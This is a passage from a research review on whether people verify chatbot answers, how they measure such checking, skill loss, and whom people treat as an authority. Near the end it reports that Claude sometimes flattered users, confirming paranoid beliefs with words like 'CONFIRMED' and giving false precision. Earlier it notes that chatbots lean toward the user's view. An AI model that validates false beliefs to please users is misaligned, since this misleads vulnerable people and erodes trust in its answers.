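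*The Decision to Verify* tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth on 199 people. They answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and plant diversity, and saw the chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers written with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further.

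When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = 0.030). Yet people with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer of those questions right. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth may have changed which mistakes people made more than how many. People also agreed somewhat more with the warm version when it was right, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. As with Liao and Sundar's chatty assistant, warmth may have raised agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

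People rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, and the warm chatbot's at 5.66. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one, and the full effect of friendliness could be larger than it measured.

Agreement with the user is harder to separate from good judgement. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who agreed more with the system's verdict trusted it more (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error. This doesn't show that agreeing made them careless, because finding an error is also a good reason to stop agreeing. People who missed an error in an explanation trusted the system about as much as people who had read one without errors.

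People are normally right to gain confidence when someone else reaches the same conclusion independently. But if the tenant asks "The increase is lawful, isn't it?" and the chatbot leans towards her view, its agreement will reflect how she asked the question and give her little evidence about the law. Palod and colleagues note that training on human ratings can make chatbots lean this way.

### Why the cues work better with people

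It is reasonable to rely on these cues. Someone who writes a clear, confident page on rent law and uses the right terms correctly has usually studied the subject, because faking such a page takes more skill than most bluffers have. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which a signal distinguishes people who have a quality from people who lack it because the second group finds the signal too difficult or expensive to send.

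A small calculation shows what happens when the cost disappears. Suppose half the people the tenant might ask know the rent rules. Of those who know, 90% can give a fluent answer, and of those who don't, only 20% can. The chance that a person who answers fluently knows the rules is then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

Hearing a fluent answer has raised her estimate from 50% to 82%. Suppose she then asks a chatbot that is right half the time and writes fluently in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. The same formula gives 50.3%, so the chatbot's fluency should barely change her estimate.

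A fluent answer from a chatbot may be very likely to be true. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, about 90% of its fluent answers will be right too. A user's reason to believe such an answer is then the chatbot's record on similar questions, and the quality of its prose gives her no further reason.

The calculation assumes that wrong answers read as well as right ones, and two studies support this. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) asked 81 people to judge texts without any information about their sources. They rated fluent falsehoods 6.28 on average and true texts 5.78. The difference favored the falsehoods, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.43). *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tried to grade its test documents for expert style and for coherence, separately from whether their claims were plausible. It dropped both grades because nearly every document scored close to the maximum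 on each, so the grades could not distinguish between documents.

Fluent language was once evidence of thought, which is more basic than expertise. Freire and colleagues recall that Descartes considered the apt use of words in endlessly varied situations the only reliable outward sign of thought, because he thought a machine might utter a few set phrases but could never respond aptly to every situation. Until recently, no machine could hold a conversation varied enough to give people a practical reason to question that test.

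### Epistemia

*Epistemological Fault Lines* argues that fluency can lead to epistemia, a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The user feels they know the answer without having judged it. Two of the paper's three authors, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, later helped run the film-trivia experiments.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues start their argument by comparing people with language models. A person who forms a judgement perceives a situation, draws on memory, reasons about causes, notices doubt and can decide not to answer. A language model receives text and repeatedly predicts a likely next piece of text. They divide each process into seven stages and find a mismatch at every one. Their conclusion depends mainly on the claim that a model distinguishes more likely continuations from less likely ones but has no separate way of marking which are true,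 so a true answer and an invented one come out of the same process and look the same.

They infer that a lower error rate would not help. Even if the chatbot was right about the tenant's rent, she accepted a conclusion that neither she nor the chatbot had weighed. In their view, access to search engines and other tools doesn't change this, and makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

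Half of that complaint, that the listener hasn't weighed the evidence herself, applies to nearly all testimony. A tenant who takes her housing lawyer's word hasn't weighed the law herself, but Hardwig's account explains why her belief can still be rational, because she has reason to think that the lawyer has. So the argument depends on the other half, the claim that the AI doesn't evaluate what it says.

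### Systems that search and test their answers

Parts of that claim are too strong even for a language model by itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that such models cannot monitor their own uncertainty and must always produce an answer. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, and much better than its readers could. Kalai and colleagues blame guessing largely on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and developers can change those tests. The puzzle experiment shows that the internal signal can also be weak.

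Models can also find faults in reasoning. Park and colleagues asked six models to look for the errors they had planted for human readers. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. One model caught 90% of the missing steps when the researchers told it to look for them, but it then also reported errors in half of the intact explanations. The models' results were uneven, but so were those of the human readers, who caught 69% of the contradictions and 39% of the missing steps. These results suggest that the models have some ability to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

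Tools make a larger difference, and the effect depends on the tool. Search fits the epistemia argument fairly well, because Singha Roy and colleagues found systems citing pages they had never opened, and a list of unread citations makes an answer more convincing without making it better founded. But when a system writes a program and runs it, whether the program fails doesn't depend on how plausible it looked. The same is true in mathematics, where AI systems now write proofs that a separate program checks line by line. These systems are counterexamples to the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a generative system has no place where claims can be tested and withdrawn, though that may be true of a language model without tools.

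They could reply that the checker does the evaluating, not the model. This is true, but a user relies on the whole system, just as a scientist who reads a thermometer relies partly on an instrument that has no beliefs.

Their worry about the user still holds. No program can check whether a rent cap applies to the tenant's building the way a proof checker tests a proof. The tenant also sees much the same prose whether the system has tested its answer, read the statute or done neither, so she can't tell from the text which it did.

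The theory is also hard to falsify. If epistemia persists when answers are accurate and well calibrated, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues maintain, no measurement of a system's answers could show that the system was free of it. Experiments can test the part of the theory that concerns users' behavior, such as whether they stop evaluating once they have a fluent answer. The film experiments bear on that part, but they provide little evidence about whether the architecture of language models is the cause, because they included no comparison with a human source.

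### The practice around the model

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that plausible language can crowd out judgement but think the comparison behind the theory is unfair. It sets a person with a body, a history, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes against a language model without its search tools, its users or the organisation that deploys it. A comparison set up this way was bound to show a deep divide. People working alone also misjudge their own confidence and mistake correlations for causes, and much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and hostile reviewers.

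They would rather examine the whole chain, from the question and the generated text to how people interpret, check and use it, and who answers for the consequences. Knowing how a model picks its next word isn't enough to judge what its text is worth to the people who use it, just as studying the movement of a pen isn't enough to judge whether the legal argument written with it is sound.

They treat epistemia as one effect of a wider condition they call "epistemic schizologia", from the Greek for dividing and for discourse. It is a split between text that looks like the product of an inquiry and the practices that would justify it, such as consulting documents, hearing criticism and taking responsibility. The split persists because designers present a plausible continuation as a finished answer, and users and institutions accept it for its source or its fluency. It can also affect a true answer,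 for instance one that presents a disputed reading of the law as settled.

The main example compares two clinicians who use the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to verify and countersign any statement before it enters the patient's record. In a theory based only on the model, the two cases are nearly the same, even though the second clinician can trace a claim to its source and somebody is answerable for it.

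This account is more useful for anyone deciding how an office should use a chatbot, because it identifies things the office can change. Unlike the architectural version, it also predicts that the same model should do less damage in a better arrangement. However, Cabitza and Colombo support their argument with no measurements, and their example assumes a conscientious clinician. If she countersigns forty statements a day without opening the guideline, the record will show forty verifications, but her patients will be no safer than those of the clinician who just asked.

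## Measuring whether people check, and whether they check less than before

Suppose the manager of a housing office wants to know whether her staff check what a chatbot tells them about rent law. She could ask them, count how often they click the links in its answers, read their chats for replies such as "where does it say that?", or search their browsing histories for visits to the city's housing page. These methods can easily give four different results, and reports about AI often quote one as if it were another.

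Only some scrutiny of a chatbot's answers is verification, which means testing a claim against evidence from a source other than the one that made it. A staff member who asks the chatbot "are you sure?" has scrutinised the answer but not verified it, because the reassurance comes from the same chatbot. A colleague who phones the city's legal department has verified the answer, but the chat contains no record of the call.

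| Measure | Where the data come from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What people say they do | Surveys | People misremember, or want to look careful |
| Clicks on sources | Browser tracking | People may check on other pages, or click only out of interest |
| Questions put back to the assistant | Chat logs | Nothing outside the chat counts |
| Checks made elsewhere | Tracking of every page a person opens | Phone calls and books don't count, and an open page may go unread |

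### Questions put back to the assistant

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people type after a chatbot answers them. They used ShareChat, a collection of chats that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to their release. They paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

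In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted the replies into checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The deadline is actually Monday"), and accepting, where the user carries on.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs. A person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labeled as checks and 200 it had labeled as challenges, and agreed with 89% of the check labels and 92% of the challenge labels. Nobody counted the checks and challenges that the model missed, so the true share could be somewhat lower or higher.

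Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for users who had just accepted one. Most of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation, which suggests that the gap mostly reflects differences between conversations and that only a small part is due to one challenge leading to another.

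How often people challenge a chatbot may depend on the task as well as on how careful they are. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in the sceptical tenth as those that opened with a writing task (14.0% compared with 5.2%). Someone who runs faulty code sees it fail, and will complain without having been especially vigilant. A conversation may also contain many challenges because the chatbot kept making mistakes.

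Biswas and Lin also used a phrase-searching program to check what support the answers offered. It flagged 31.9% of the answers as invoking research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. In a small audit, only about 67% of the flagged answers actually appealed to an authority, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. Such appeals would still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1.

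The 1.33% probably understates how many sources users saw, because the collections did not keep everything on the screen. For ChatGPT and Gemini, they have no separate record of the sources displayed beside an answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) tested nine chatbots on 30 factual questions in July 2025 and found that all nine placed references within their answers, with ChatGPT averaging 9.5 per answer. The logs are therefore decent evidence that chatbots often appeal to authority in words, but they don't reliably show how often users had no link to follow.

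An answer's wording was only weakly related to whether users questioned it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was only 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Users were more likely to question answers that contained a web address, perhaps because chatbots give links on matters where people care about being right.

The logs don't record whether a user clicked a link or opened another website, so someone who verified an answer and then carried on counts as accepting it. Biswas and Lin also did not judge whether the answers were right. Accepting a correct answer is not a mistake, and challenging one may leave the user worse off.

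A less obvious gap is that the data include an answer only if the user replied to it. The tenant who asked one question about her rent, read the answer and paid would not appear. The last answer in a longer conversation would also be missing, though it may often be the one the user acted on.

### What people say they do

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a chat. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they handled the output of language models. Of these, 38% said they always verified it, 51% selectively and 11% never.

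The 38% is probably too high. Some people who said they always verified the output also admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries. The survey also showed participants an example of a chatbot making something up, and at least two said it had shaken their trust. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the group may not resemble users in general.

Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. This is consistent with selective checking, since people who check only some output rely on the rest unchecked. Selective checking can be sensible. One participant trusted the information completely when errors were acceptable, and 70–80% when it had to be correct.

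Other surveys cover whether people click on links. Ipsos, a polling company, conducted one for the Association of Online Publishers, which represents British publishers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its results. The Brussels Times gives 41% for search results without AI.

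The Brussels Times presents the 26% as the share who click to verify the information, but Reeves says only that they would click. People click on an ordinary search result to get an answer, whereas a ChatGPT user already has one. The gap between 41% and 26% therefore doesn't show that chatbot users check less. The association also has a reason to emphasise low numbers, because publishers lose income when readers don't visit their sites.

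Chatbot users and search users also click through to news stories for different reasons. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey covering 27 countries, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source.

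In the same survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to news from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. The gap mainly reflects how few people get news from chatbots. Only 9% of respondents used them for news at all, so the 4% is roughly four in ten of those users.

### What people click

Tracking people's browsers avoids relying on what they say they do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 these people made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

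On visits to pages with an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the Overview 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

This doesn't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, reports that 60% of searches beginning with a question word produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches one or two words long. Someone who asks when the clocks go back may need only a one-line answer, and so may not click on a link with or without a summary. Chapekis and colleagues found that the differences held when they controlled for the form of the query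 and the habits of each user, but they could not control for everything, such as how much the answer mattered to the person.

People report clicking links in surveys far more often than tracking shows. Tobitt (2025), in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, reports a poll of 1,000 American adults in which only 4.4% said they never clicked a link after an AI Overview, while 13.3% said they did so every time. If everyone searched equally often, that 13.3% alone would produce clicks on at least 13.3% of visits. Tracking found clicks on about 9%, counting links in the summary and in the results below it. The two studies used different people, and the tracking recorded only the next page each person opened. Still, another 30.5% of those polled said they clicked "often", so some of them were almost certainly overstating it.

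People may rarely click references even when their task is to judge whether an answer is true. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to use the nine chatbots and assess the accuracy of their answers, without mentioning references. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%. The sample was very small, and some students may already have known the answer to one of the questions, why leaves change colour in the fall.

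### Checks made elsewhere

*The Decision to Verify*, the experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, used a browser extension to record every page that its 199 participants opened while they answered six questions. Excluding AI tools and AI summaries, only 1% of those pages came from the chatbot's links. Participants who wanted a second source nearly always found their own, so even a complete record of clicks on the chatbot's sources would miss most of the checking.

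Most participants checked on either all six questions or none. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions. Participants were less likely to look elsewhere if they generally trusted chatbots, and more likely to if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference.

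These people probably checked more than they would have at home. They knew the extension was tracking them, earned a small bonus for accuracy and had a "Web Search" button on every page. Just opening a page of search results was also enough to count as checking.

Opening more of these pages did not predict more correct answers, but the researchers had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead. One question asked which animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a single man-eating animal, a tigress in Champawat, but many pages name the mosquito. Someone could check the chatbot's answer against an independent page and still get it wrong. Consulting another AI source did predict accuracy, although two AI systems may draw on the same mistaken page.

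### What would count as a lost habit

None of this shows that people check less than they used to, because the rate of checking may always have been low. Even without an AI summary, people in the browsing study clicked a search result on only 15% of visits. Biswas and Lin studied conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, but they compared conversations and tasks, not years.

Suppose the manager finds that her staff looked up the law after half of the chatbot's answers in 2024 and after a quarter of them in 2026. The same people may have lost the habit of checking. They may have lost some of their skill at reading statutes and now see little point in opening one. Or careful staff may have left and been replaced by people who never checked, in which case no individual started checking less. The chatbot may also have become more reliable, so that checking less often was reasonable.

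Comparing heavy and light users at one point in time can't show whether using AI more makes people check less. In the publishers' survey, around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month said they ended their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves takes this as evidence that habitual use causes people to stop looking further. But people who are satisfied with AI answers will probably use AI more, which could produce the same pattern even if no one's checking habits changed.

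### Searching less after adopting a chatbot

Following the same people over time is more informative. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues of 2,041 Americans who began using a chatbot in 2022 or 2023. The researchers tracked their desktop web browsing before and after they started, and compared it with the browsing of people who had not yet started.

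For about five months after adopting a chatbot, the new users searched the web as much as before. Their searches then began to fall, eventually to 21.7% below their average before adoption. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a website held steady. Padilla and colleagues suggest that people spent the first months learning which questions a chatbot handled well, and only then stopped double-checking its answers with a web search.

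This is good evidence that the same people changed their behaviour, but it isn't clear that they had been checking anything. Searches would also drop if people started asking a chatbot questions they used to google, such as "how do I bleed a radiator". To distinguish this from a drop in checking, the researchers would need to see whether people used to search for a topic just after asking a chatbot about it. The tracking data ended in 2023, so anyone they followed for more than 20 weeks must have adopted a chatbot by about August of that year. These early adopters may not behave like people who started later.

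Falling website traffic is even weaker evidence. The UCLA Anderson Review article cites an analysis by the marketing firm Seer Interactive in which clicks on ordinary search results fell by 41% in a year, even for searches without an AI Overview, and the cause of that drop is unknown.

### Mathematics students

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, published in May 2026, uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with a graph on the screen. If students were using AI, their time on word problems should have fallen relative to their time on graph problems.

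*Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use AI, response times on the two kinds of problem did not diverge. That makes it unlikely that students had just become faster at word problems.

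The placement tests also included a few randomly chosen questions that measured what students had retained. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a problem right, that fall would reduce the share to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because some students used AI during the test.

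The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and four of the five work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, their comparison of supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without AI. The students tested in 2025 were not the ones tested in 2021, so the results suggest that later students learned a skill less well than earlier students did, rather than that anyone lost a skill.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Because access was random, a change in who uses AI cannot explain these results.

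Neither study measured whether students checked a chatbot's answers. The studies are indirectly relevant because a student who has not learned to solve a word problem will find it harder to notice when a chatbot gets one wrong.

### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun using one. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

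In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined without AI. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of loss.

The review treats the finding as an early signal because the researchers did not assign doctors or periods at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Polish result is best read alongside *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial with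 a comparison planned in advance and doctors with different levels of experience.

If the Polish drop was real, a change in who used the tool probably doesn't explain it, since all the doctors were already experienced and worked at centres that had adopted the AI. But the detection rate doesn't show why doctors missed adenomas. They may have become worse at recognising them, or they may have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched the screen less carefully. The second would be a lost habit, and probably easier to reverse. Either way, the study measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not whether they checked its output.

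### Losing judgement and getting it back

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing the habit itself in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, which followed 43 senior software engineering students who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. Some described letting the AI make design decisions and then write code they could no longer evaluate. They ended up with a program they had created but did not understand, which made them rely on the AI even more.

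These are students' own accounts, and there was no comparison group without AI. Students also get lost in large programs that they write themselves. But the accounts describe how people can lose both the habit of checking and the ability to do it, because someone who stops reviewing the AI's code soon knows too little about the program to start again.

Cassee and colleagues learned of this only from focus groups and from what students wrote in their own words, because multiple-choice survey questions revealed none of it. The housing manager might therefore learn more by asking her staff to describe the last answer they used than by asking how often they check.

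Some of the students recovered their judgement before the semester ended. They said that relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI had given them the time and knowledge to do so. They began asking the AI to work in small steps that they could test, editing its plans before it wrote any code, and having it explain the code it produced. Some were learning about the technology for the first time, so they had partly lacked this knowledge from the start.

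## Finding out whom people treat as a source of truth

Suppose the housing manager learns that her staff compare half of the chatbot's answers with advice from the city's legal department. She still doesn't know which they believe when the two conflict. One employee may drop the chatbot's answer because a lawyer contradicts it, while another decides that the lawyer must have missed something. She can't tell these employees apart as long as the chatbot and the lawyers agree.

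### The test by disagreement

The best test of authority is what people do when two sources disagree, because siding with one means using it to judge the other. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her blood test is normal, and a chatbot tells her it points to an iron deficiency. If she buys iron tablets, she has used the chatbot to judge the doctor, and if she decides that chatbots don't understand blood tests, she has done the reverse. She may also doubt both and ask a pharmacist.

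The source a person consults second isn't necessarily the one she trusts more. A patient might check her doctor's advice with a chatbot, take its objection back to him, and accept his explanation. She has checked the doctor, but she still defers to him. People also tend to check with whatever source is easiest to reach. A chatbot answers at midnight for free, while a second appointment may take weeks, so people could easily check doctors against chatbots more often than the reverse even if they all ranked doctors higher.

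In the experiments with rigged chatbots, participants weighed the machine's answer against their own, not against a second source. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes another such experiment. Atakan Atamer and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 482 American adults a personal dilemma with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. After they chose, an AI response either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Agreement made them more confident. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them more likely to see the AI as machine-like and bad at understanding emotions.

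These participants used their own opinion to judge the chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many of the students who talked to a chatbot instead judged their own answers by the chatbot's, and gave up correct factual answers. The same person may well trust a chatbot more than herself about physics but less about her marriage.

### Doctors and chatbots

In health surveys, people come fairly close to ranking a chatbot against a professional. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 American adults from October 2025. Respondents said how often they got health information from each of seven sources, then rated the information from the sources they ever used. In the table, "highly" combines the answers "extremely" and "very".

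| Source | Use it at least sometimes | Users who call it highly accurate | Users who call it highly convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 85% | 65% | 49% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% | 40% |
| AI chatbots | 22% | 18% | 48% |

By these ratings, doctors and other providers still have far more authority than chatbots. The survey also found that 76% of Americans said they came across conflicting health information at least sometimes, and 54% said it was at least somewhat difficult to know which information to trust when they did. These answers show how hard people find the choice, but not which source they end up believing.

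Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether they used chatbots for any of eight health reasons. About a third (34%) used them for at least one. A quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and between 20% and 25% used them to understand lab results or to learn more about treatments or a doctor's diagnosis.

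"Learning more about a doctor's diagnosis" covers both a patient who wants a Latin word explained and one who suspects the doctor is wrong, but only the second is testing the doctor's authority. The 15% of adults who used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor may have deferred to them more, because if someone follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home, no doctor gets the chance to disagree.

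Small differences in wording can also create trends that don't exist. In October 2025, 22% of Americans said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, and another 18% said they rarely did. In June 2026, 34% said they used chatbots for one of the eight reasons. Use appears to have risen if the October figure leaves out people who answered "rarely", and to have fallen if it includes them, for a total of about 40%. The two questions are too different to support either conclusion.

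Gallup found that people mostly use AI alongside their doctors. According to HealthLeaders' *Americans turning to AI to supplement healthcare visits* (2026), 25% of Americans had used an AI tool for health information or advice. Over half of recent users said they used it because they preferred to do their own research before or after seeing a doctor.

TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession"* (2026) reports a much higher figure, from a poll by Use.AI, an AI company with a commercial interest in the subject. Of 15,428 respondents, 53% said they used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agreed with it. Another 46% said that credentials now carried less weight. The article doesn't explain how the company found its respondents, and if they were mostly AI users, the 53% can't be generalized to the public. The question also measured only whether people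 checked, not what they concluded. Use.AI's chief executive, Ihor Herasymov, conceded that people can use AI to reach "better questions without becoming qualified to judge the answers".

### Low trust and heavy use

In the October survey, 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate and 58% called it somewhat accurate. In the June survey, 95% of chatbot health users found the information at least somewhat helpful. These results are compatible because a somewhat accurate answer is worth having if the alternative is no answer. Pasquini and colleagues found that people without health insurance were more likely to use chatbots for health, even after accounting for age and income. Some people may rely heavily on a chatbot they trust only a little because they can't afford a doctor.

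People also gave practical reasons for using chatbots. In the June survey, 28% of Americans mentioned getting information quickly, 22% mentioned the low or zero cost, and 18% had questions they felt uncomfortable talking about. Convenience in general explains less than one might expect, since users rated chatbots no more convenient than doctors.

Averages can hide a great deal of trust among the people who actually rely on a chatbot. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, but the figure was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. If a tenth of people are users, the overall figure should be

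0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 17% = 19.7%

which matches the 20% the institute reported. The low average is therefore mostly the opinion of people who don't use chatbots for news. The health survey had a similar split. Among people who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Neither survey shows whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

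People can also distrust AI as a force in society without distrusting a particular answer it gives. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), another Pew survey, covered 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that about half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and six in ten read the AI summaries in search results. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although younger people use chatbots more.

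When Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents how chatbots affected them personally, about 30% said chatbots helped keep them informed and only 5% said chatbots made them less informed. A tenant can worry that AI will take her job or leak her data and still believe what it tells her about rent caps. Surveys of attitudes to AI are therefore a poor way to find out whether someone treats it as an authority.

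### Chatbots as judges of the news

The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, came closer to the test by disagreement in *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*. In 2025 it asked people where they would usually go to check something important in online news that they suspected was false, and they could name several places. Press Gazette reports that 38% named a news source they trusted, 14% social media and 9% AI chatbots. Younger people were more likely than others to name chatbots.

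That question is about which source people use to judge another. In 2025, people still chose news organisations far more often than chatbots, but they were saying what they would do rather than reporting what they had done.

The institute's 2026 survey, which the polling company YouGov ran with almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, suggests that the use of chatbots for news is growing slowly. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, with no increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

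Among people who used chatbots for news, 33% said they asked them to assess how reliable a news source was. That is only about 3% of everyone surveyed. This use ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. Readers there may have good reason to want an outside opinion on their news sources.

### Users who defer openly

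Surveys depend on what people report about themselves, whereas conversations show how they actually address a chatbot. In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values.

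Transcripts rarely show what someone values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a person's. This standard is loose, because a model could meet it even if it rated every severe case as moderate.

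Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, and less than 1% of those on software development. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound because people who have been misled may not know it or may never come back to mention it.

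They also recorded "authority projection", in which a user treats the assistant as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. In a mild case, the user occasionally writes something like "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly places the AI's judgement above her own, and in a severe case she submits to it completely. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master". The classifier also wrongly flagged some conversations in which users required Claude to call them "Master".

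Severe authority projection was rare, but it occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs of actual harm were more common in conversations where users projected more authority. Sharma and colleagues do not treat the projection itself as harmful, because people commonly and appropriately see doctors as authorities.

Authority projection covers only authority that users express. The tenant who asked about her rent and then paid had no reason to call the chatbot an expert, so her conversation would probably score "none", even though she accepted its answer as final. The low rates therefore provide little evidence about how common informal authority is.

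### Agreement that looks like deference

Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations where Claude had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was flattering validation. For example, some users believed that relatives or government agencies were spying on them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". The next most common mechanism was false precision about things nobody could know, while outright fabrication was rare.

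This ranking counts how often each mechanism appeared, not how strongly it changed anyone's beliefs. A model that reads only the transcript will probably also spot flattery more easily than a plausible invented fact. Still, the result complicates the idea of a chatbot as an authority, because a user who seems to defer to it may have brought the belief herself and had the chatbot agree. Having the chatbot disagree with her could test this. If she then dismissed it, as many people did in the Michigan experiment, she had been using it to endorse a view she already held.

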